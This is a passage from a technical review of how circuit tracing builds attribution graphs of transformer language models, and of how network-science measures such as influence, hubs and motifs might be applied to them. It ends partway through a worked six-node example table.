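# Network science methods for attribution graphs of transformer language models

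## Transformers, features and networks: the background

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a transformer but leaves no written description of the resulting procedure, so researchers have to study the model's internals to learn how it reached an answer. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its newer methods, circuit tracing, represents a model's processing of a single prompt as a network called an attribution graph. The nodes stand for pieces of information active in the model, and the arrows stand for the effect of one piece on another. Network science, which studies patterns of connection in networks of any kind, from food webs to gene regulation, already has measures for such graphs.

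### How a transformer predicts a token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The example throughout is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes this prompt with "Austin".

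The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. That list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe everything that follows as a running sum. Each token position has one such vector, its residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in. After $L$ blocks the vector at position $i$ is

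$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of the attention layer in block $\ell$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) in the same block.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to position $i$. The attention pattern $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$ at or before it, and the matrices $W_O W_V$ set what gets copied. In the example the last token is "is", so anything the model has computed about Dallas at earlier positions can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. MLP layers act on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, pass each resulting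 number (a neuron) through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply the result by a second matrix. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The running sum lets a late layer use the output of an early one directly, without the layers in between having to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues describe these direct connections as "virtual weights", which link any two layers however far apart they are. When the model is drawn as a network, arrows that skip many layers are therefore normal, even though the layers come in a fixed order.

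### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are hard to use as the nodes of such a network, though they seem the natural choice, because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

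Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They made artificial inputs $x$ with $n$ features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed $x$ into $m$ dimensions, as $h = Wx$, and then reconstructed it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature active all the time, the network represented the five most important features and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, it represented more than five, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more complex arrangements. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five.

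Superposition causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Sparse features are seldom active together, which limits the interference, and the ReLU can remove much of what remains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. But it fits what people find in real neurons, and it suggests looking for feature directions instead of studying individual neurons.

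Here, a feature is a learned direction in a model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Researchers find features by training an auxiliary network with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive. One such network is the sparse autoencoder. Circuit tracing uses a related network, the transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer with features in place of neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features. Nearly all of them are inactive on any one prompt, so a graph of the active ones could be small enough to read.

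Neurons and features both have drawbacks as nodes. The case against neurons is weaker than it once looked, since *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result from the same researchers that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Features can be too narrow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the current form of the attribution graph, examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. What a person would count as one concept can therefore occupy many nodes, which affects any measure based on counting nodes and edges.

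### From hand-traced circuits to computed graphs

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. Olah and colleagues (2020) started this line of research with *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. In that essay, a circuit's nodes are directions in activation space and its edges are the network's own weights. Later authors have used the word more loosely, for almost any subgraph of components whose edges come from an experiment or an estimate of influence.

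Finding the early circuits took a lot of manual work. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found induction heads. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token. In larger models, researchers usually guessed at a mechanism and tested the guess by activation patching, which means replacing one component's activity with its activity from a different prompt and checking whether the output changes.

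Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with a procedure that recursively patches components and keeps those that affect the model's output. The method takes a lot of compute because each test requires another run of the model, so other researchers used gradients instead to estimate the effects of many interventions at once. These methods identified important heads and layers but did not explain what they represented.

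Sparse features supplied the missing labels. Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. used transcoders to compute graphs of feature-to-feature effects on single prompts. Ameisen et al. extended the approach with features that can write to many later layers, error terms for what the features don't capture, and a pruning procedure. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a code library for open models and an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data, where anyone can generate a graph from a prompt.

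### The vocabulary of graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of them. In an attribution graph, each edge points from cause to effect and has a weight, which gives the size of the effect and may be negative. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues made the Dallas graph readable by merging features with related meanings into supernodes, groups that count as one node. Six nodes are enough to show the main steps: "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital", "say Austin" and the output token "Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" and "say Austin" to the output. A second runs from "capital" through "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". Three more edges each skip a step. One runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", and the other two run from "Texas" and "say a capital" directly to the output.

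A node's degree is its number of edges. In a directed graph, degree splits into in-degree (incoming edges) and out-degree (outgoing edges). Here, "say Austin" has an in-degree of three and an out-degree of one. A path is a sequence of edges that follows the arrows, and a cycle is a path that returns to its starting node. Attribution graphs have no cycles, because within one prediction a transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones.

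Four more terms describe larger patterns:

- A hub is a node with far more connections, or far more paths through it, than most.
- A community is a group of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would produce.
- A motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often than chance would produce.
- A null model gives "chance" a definite meaning: it is a family of randomised graphs that keep chosen properties of the real one.

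The last of these does most of the work, as the Dallas diagram can show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in many of their graphs one node affects another both directly and through a third. They matched this to the feedforward loop, a motif familiar from biological networks. The six-node diagram contains three such loops, which sounds like a lot for eight edges. But put six nodes in a fixed order, scatter eight edges at random over the fifteen pairs that point forwards, and the average number of feedforward loops is about two and a half. Three is unremarkable. (People also chose and simplified those six nodes by hand, so the count would say little about Claude in any case.)

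### The cost of reading graphs by hand

Real attribution graphs are much larger than that. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, often leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then looks up the text on which each important feature is active, labels the feature, groups features into supernodes and traces the paths between them.

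Estimates of how long this takes agree fairly well. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. These are impressions from the people who built the method, not timed trials, and they describe the cases that worked. The same team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so each useful explanation takes more time than each graph, and how much more depends on how soon a researcher gives up on the other prompts.

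Language models can now do part of this labour cheaply. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group them into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about sixty cents for a denser one of about 585. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, the state or country, in 97. Suppressing those groups lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups were causally relevant as well as plausibly labelled. The tests covered one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and mostly simple questions, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. Notably for network analysis, the pipeline groups and names features from their descriptions, without using the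 edges between them.

Even when labels are easy to produce, large numbers of graphs are still hard to study. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and reviewed the top ten by hand. Two seemed worth presenting. This method can find interesting individual graphs, but it doesn't show what the thousand graphs have in common or how graphs for one kind of task differ from graphs for another.

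This limitation is central to *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review published in August 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. By then users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. At one to two hours per graph, one person would need several working years to read them all. The review calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers tend to find general algorithms only when they study many related prompts together. The review's open questions include whether graph analysis can become more systematic or even automatic, and whether researchers can merge graphs or otherwise obtain a more global picture of the circuits.

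Network measures could help people interpret attribution graphs and compare them across prompts, tasks and models. They take very little compute, need no labels, and reduce graphs with entirely different features to comparable numbers. But those numbers may reflect the method more than the model. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues observed that their pruned graphs often have nodes in every layer at the last token but only in early layers at the tokens before it. They took this as a sign that models fetch information from earlier tokens early on. Yet the pattern appears only after pruning, and they also note that their choice of transcoder makes long-range edges more prominent. Counts of hubs, loops or communities depend on all of these choices. The question is therefore whether network measures help with interpretation and comparison, or mostly reflect how the graphs were built.

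## How circuit tracing builds a graph from one prompt

Circuit tracing takes four steps. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, replace those layers with it, correct the modified model so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt, and then calculate the direct effect of every active feature on every later one. Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, but the same transcoder can be used for any number of prompts. Every step affects how the finished graph is connected, so readers need to know what an edge represents to interpret a count of edges or loops.

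### Training the cross-layer transcoder

MLP layers are the main obstacle to measuring how one feature affects another. A feature direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an effect that passes through an MLP layer depends on everything else active at the time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by using transcoders. A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream and, if active, writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, for a given input, transcoders and attention heads with fixed patterns form a strictly linear graph without any approximation of nonlinear functions.

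Dunefsky and colleagues gave each layer its own transcoder. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. In a 12-layer model, a feature in layer 3 would have one encoder vector for reading and ten decoder vectors for writing. The feature activations $z^{\ell}$ in layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

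$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. One measures how far the reconstruction is from the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, and the other penalises active features:

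$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. It includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate. The penalty also favours features that write to many layers. If a model repeats an operation in five successive layers, one cross-layer feature can cover all five and incur about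 one feature's penalty, while per-layer features would incur five times as much.

The largest transcoder for 18L, an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, has 10 million features. On average, 88 of them are active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, with an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip). Training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800 hours. Groups can train their own with open software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

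### From a rough copy to an exact one

The replacement model uses the reconstructions $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ in place of all the MLP outputs and runs the attention layers as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest transcoder for 18L, it did for about 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and because an error in an early layer can grow in later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar 59% for a transcoder with 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small, though not necessarily on comparable tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives about 50% for full replacement.

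A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$. They then fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add an error term $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ to each MLP reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ at each position. This makes all activations and output scores match the original exactly.

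The local model matches the original model on the prompt by construction. Even a transcoder with random weights would match, because the error terms would make up the difference, so the match can't be used to judge the quality of the features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The local model is simpler than the original because, with attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at each feature.

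### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph has four types of node:

- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position. A feature that is active on two tokens gives two nodes.
- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Error nodes, which carry the error terms. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.
- Output nodes, one for each candidate next token that the researcher wants to explain.

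An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, meaning the amount by which one unit of source activation changes the target's input. The virtual weight answers a simple question: if the source writes its decoder vectors into the residual stream, how much of what it wrote arrives at the target's position and layer, in the direction that the target's encoder reads? Written out in full, the edge weight is

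$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

with $\ell_s, c_s$ the layer and token position of the source and $\ell_t, c_t$ those of the target. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how a change in the residual stream at one place changes it at another. The triangle means that the calculation treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants.

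With those held constant, information can travel in only two ways. It can stay at its position and move up a layer, or an attention head can copy it to a later position. The Jacobian is therefore a sum over every route from source to target:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

Each $\pi_p$ is the product of the steps along one path. A step within the residual stream changes nothing, and a step through an attention head multiplies by the head's attention weight and its copying matrix. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so a single edge can combine a great many paths through attention heads. An edge excludes paths through other features because the calculation stops at every MLP output. Those effects appear as separate edges into and out of the intermediate feature.

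This setup explains why a feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. The residual stream at the target is a sum of vectors, each of which some earlier node wrote and the fixed attention patterns carried there. The target's encoder takes a dot product with that sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each term is one edge weight, so

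$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where $s$ runs over the embedding, error and feature nodes at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. Some transcoders also have an encoder bias, including the per-layer ones that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use. The bias adds a constant to the total.

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 0.5 from "Dallas" and −1 from error nodes. Its pre-activation is 4.5, and if its threshold is 1, its activation is also 4.5. The edge from "Texas" might have a weight of 3 because "Texas" has an activation of 6 and the virtual weight between the two features is 0.5. On another prompt, "Texas" might have an activation of only 2, and the edge's weight would be 1. If the total fell below the threshold, "say Austin" would be inactive and would not appear in the graph. So both the weight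 of an edge and its existence depend on the prompt, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the computation needed for a graph grows with the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's open library, which does this for models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Neuronpedia runs it for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B. Long prompts have too many active features for a full graph, so users can limit how many features the library traces back from. A version packaged from a fork of the main project sets this limit to 7,500 by default. These settings therefore affect the graph before pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence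 on the output.

### How well the graph predicts interventions

To test whether the graph describes the original model, researchers have to change something in the model and compare the effects with what the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model. They then compared each change with the influence that the graph assigned to that pair of features over all direct and indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. In a similar test on the model's output, a node's influence predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

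The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it is probably due in part to the experimental setup. The experiments held attention patterns fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that this makes direct effects between features almost certain to agree with the graph. Indirect effects, where feature A changes B and B changes C, are the informative cases. The correlation also uses absolute values, so it doesn't measure whether the graph gets the sign of an effect right.

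In a second, broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change inside the local replacement model and the original model, then measured how similar the resulting changes were in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 60 to 80%, where 100% would mean that both models changed in exactly the same direction. Agreement fell with each further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. This suggests that network analysts can trust short paths more than long ones, and can trust which nodes are connected more than the exact weights far from the source.

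Targeted interventions give better results. Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B and found features for Texas, as Lindsey and colleagues had in Claude. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual activation. The probability of "Austin", originally the most likely answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but weaker evidence for the exact edge weights, because the changes were so large. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well past zero to change an answer, and they suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly.

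Goodfire's replication is useful because other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and in 2023 researchers found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder found features that promote large numbers, but the years promoted by the most influential one did not clearly depend on the starting year, as they did for the neurons. The method thus found relevant parts of the model, but its features divided the computation differently from the neurons.

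### What the graph leaves out

The most serious gap is that the graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to a particular token. An edge can show that information moved from one token to another, but the graph treats the attention pattern as given. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this makes the graphs "essentially useless". They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" mostly shows edges from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the induction example, the graph likewise shows "Sally" leading to "Sally" but leaves out the matching "Aunt".

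The gap can also make an important node look unimportant. 18L, a smaller model related to Claude, completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to direct attention. Such a node scores low on any importance measure based on the graph's edges, and pruning may remove it.

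Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this. A head's attention score, before the softmax, multiplies the residual stream at the position doing the attending by the residual stream at the position it might attend to. If each residual stream is a sum of feature vectors $v$ with activations $z$, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

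$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i z_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

For "Aunt Sally", the important pairs include features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed such a feature from the "Sally" token, only within the relevant heads' attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* addresses the same question differently, by splitting the space in which heads match positions into a few interpretable parts.

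To identify which attention heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. With this change, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. The graph also cannot contain feedforward loops, in which A connects to C both directly and through B, because the direct edge would have to skip B's layer. Transcoder graphs of the same model can contain many of these loops.

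Inactive features are also missing from the graph. Claude has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. This suppression helps explain the answer, but the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph leaves out both their nodes and the negative edges into them. Counts of inhibitory connections will therefore tend to be too low. Finally, error nodes can hide a large part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

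### Other graphs of the same computation

Per-layer transcoders are easier to train than cross-layer ones, and the edges are calculated the same way. Hanna and Ameisen used them to trace Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Per-layer transcoders produce deeper graphs. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length from input to output of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. The cross-layer graphs also attributed less influence to error nodes. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the output started at the token embeddings instead of at errors, compared with 37% for the per-layer version.

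Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not reflect how the model computes its output. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph does not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes logical functions, where the true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder produced the right outputs but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. This kind of substitution would change path lengths and loop counts in an attribution graph. A post on the same project, a one-week research sprint, adds preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language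 models.

Another option is to skip transcoders and use the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this with a method called RelP, which adapts an older technique known as layerwise relevance propagation. RelP leaves the model's forward calculation alone and simplifies only the backward one. It treats attention patterns, normalisation denominators and the curved part of each neuron's activation function as constants. In many current models a neuron multiplies two inputs together, and a plain gradient would credit the full product to both of them, so RelP halves the gradient there. With these rules, the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's score is its activation times the simplified gradient of the output measure $m$:

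$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = v(x)\, \frac{\partial\, m}{\partial\, v(x)}$$

The same approach gives weights for edges between neurons. Arora and colleagues tested it on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", which should lead to "are" and not "is". Because they had matched singular and plural sentences, they replaced the activation in the formula with the difference in activation between the two. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed it almost completely. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of the MLP layer instead of the neurons inside it, which alone made circuits about 100 times larger.

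Neuron graphs need no extra training and have no reconstruction errors, since neurons are part of the model. But the nodes can be harder to label, and subject–verb agreement is a simple task.

Component graphs are much coarser. Their nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so a graph of GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, plus its input and output. A common way to weight the edges is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Attribution patching is the gradient-based shortcut for activation patching with a contrasting prompt. One gradient can give a poor estimate when the model responds nonlinearly, so integrated gradients averages several of them, taken at points between the contrasting prompt $x'$ and the original $x$. For a single node, Arora and colleagues write this as

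$$\mathrm{IG}(v) \approx \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial\, m}{\partial\, v}\bigg|_{v = v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\left(v(x) - v(x')\right)}$$

EAP-IG applies the averaging to edges. Its scores describe a contrast between two prompts, unlike an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt. If the contrasting prompt names Oakland where the original names Dallas, a component that responds to "capital" in the same way on both prompts scores zero, even though it helps produce the answer. An attribution graph of the Dallas prompt would include that component.

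*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) builds a component graph from a single run of the model, without a contrast, gradients or training. Its method, UNPACK, starts from the output and divides the credit for it among earlier components. It traces what each attention head copied and, unlike attribution graphs, what determined where the head attended. Within each layer, the edge scores predicted the effects of cutting a component's connections well, with Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task, so a search for hubs in a single graph of this kind would always find the first layer. Chen and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they compared the prompts with matched ones that lacked the task.

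### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Transcoder graphs and neuron graphs overlap more than one would expect. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open sets of transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

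In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6% of the transcoder's features in the 1B model and 37% in the 27B model. They are active far more often than other features, so they account for 58% of all activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every set of transcoders but one, which has about 38%. In early layers, they make up at most a third of the nodes.

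Neuron features also seem to be the most reliable part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million, only 22,000 reappeared, and just under half of those were neuron features. They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the real MLP layer, to test whether the two respond similarly to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features.

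Transcoders are still useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, transcoder features picked out the right phrase about 76% of the time and neurons almost never did. In another case, the transcoder had clean features for the colour red, where the model used three neurons that each responded to several things. The main results also cover only per-layer transcoders on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a preliminary result from two small models, the more a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron.

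The instability may be the bigger problem for network analysis. If two groups trace the same prompt in the same model but train their transcoders separately, they should expect many of the nodes to differ, especially in the early layers. The number of hubs or loops could still be the same, but checking this requires retraining the transcoder and counting again.

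## Turning a traced graph into a measurable network

Even with one transcoder and one prompt, an attribution graph isn't ready for network analysis. Its edges have signs, its weights have no common scale, some of its nodes represent transcoder error, and it can have millions of edges. Most network measures need a smaller graph with non-negative weights, and some need a graph without weights or directions. Researchers therefore convert the graph first, usually by calculating each node's influence on the output and removing whatever has little influence.

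### From edge weights to influence

An edge weight covers only a direct effect. "Dallas" can matter a great deal to the answer "Austin" without any edge to it, because its effect passes through "Texas". Influence adds up the effects along every path. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total entering the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\left|A_{s \to t}\right|}{\sum_{r} \left|A_{r \to t}\right|}$$

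Here $A_{s \to t}$ is the original weight, $r$ runs over all nodes with an edge into $t$, and $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The shares entering any node add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If "Texas" supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output, the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" to the output has a strength of 45%.

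Multiplying the matrix $A$ by itself adds up these products. Each entry of $A^2$ is the total strength of all two-step paths between a pair of nodes, each entry of $A^3$ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The total over all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The closed form follows from multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$: every term cancels except $I$, so the two are inverses, and subtracting $I$ leaves the paths of at least one step. The series always ends, because a graph without cycles has a longest path and every higher power of $A$ is zero. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing the facts stored in a model, prunes its graphs with a similar total, and derives the closed form under the more general condition that the norm of $A$ is below 1.

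The influence of node $n$ is then its total effect on the outputs $o$, weighted by their probabilities $p_o$:

$$I_n = \sum_{o} p_o\, B_{on}$$

With a single output of weight 1, the influence $I_n$ is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through node $n$. At each step, the walk chooses among the incoming edges in proportion to their shares. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use this single-output version to compare a model's graphs before and after they edit a fact, since each node's influence is then a share of one answer's attribution.

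Influence is closely related to Katz centrality, which Leo Katz proposed in 1953 to measure status in social groups. Katz centrality also sums over paths of every length, but it multiplies each $k$-step path by $\alpha^k$, where $\alpha$ is a constant small enough for the series to converge. Influence does not discount paths by length, so a long path is weak only if its shares are small. Influence also counts only paths that end at an output, while Katz centrality counts paths to or from every node.

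### A worked example with six nodes

A small version of the Dallas graph shows the arithmetic. It has the same six nodes as before, with "Dallas" and "capital" as token embeddings. The weights are invented, and for simplicity it omits error nodes and any direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

| Edge | Weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 1.00 |
| capital → say a capital | 3 | 1.00 |
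| Texas → say Austin | 3 | 0.75 |
| say a capital → say Austin | 1 | 0.25 |
| say Austin → output | 6 | 0.60 |
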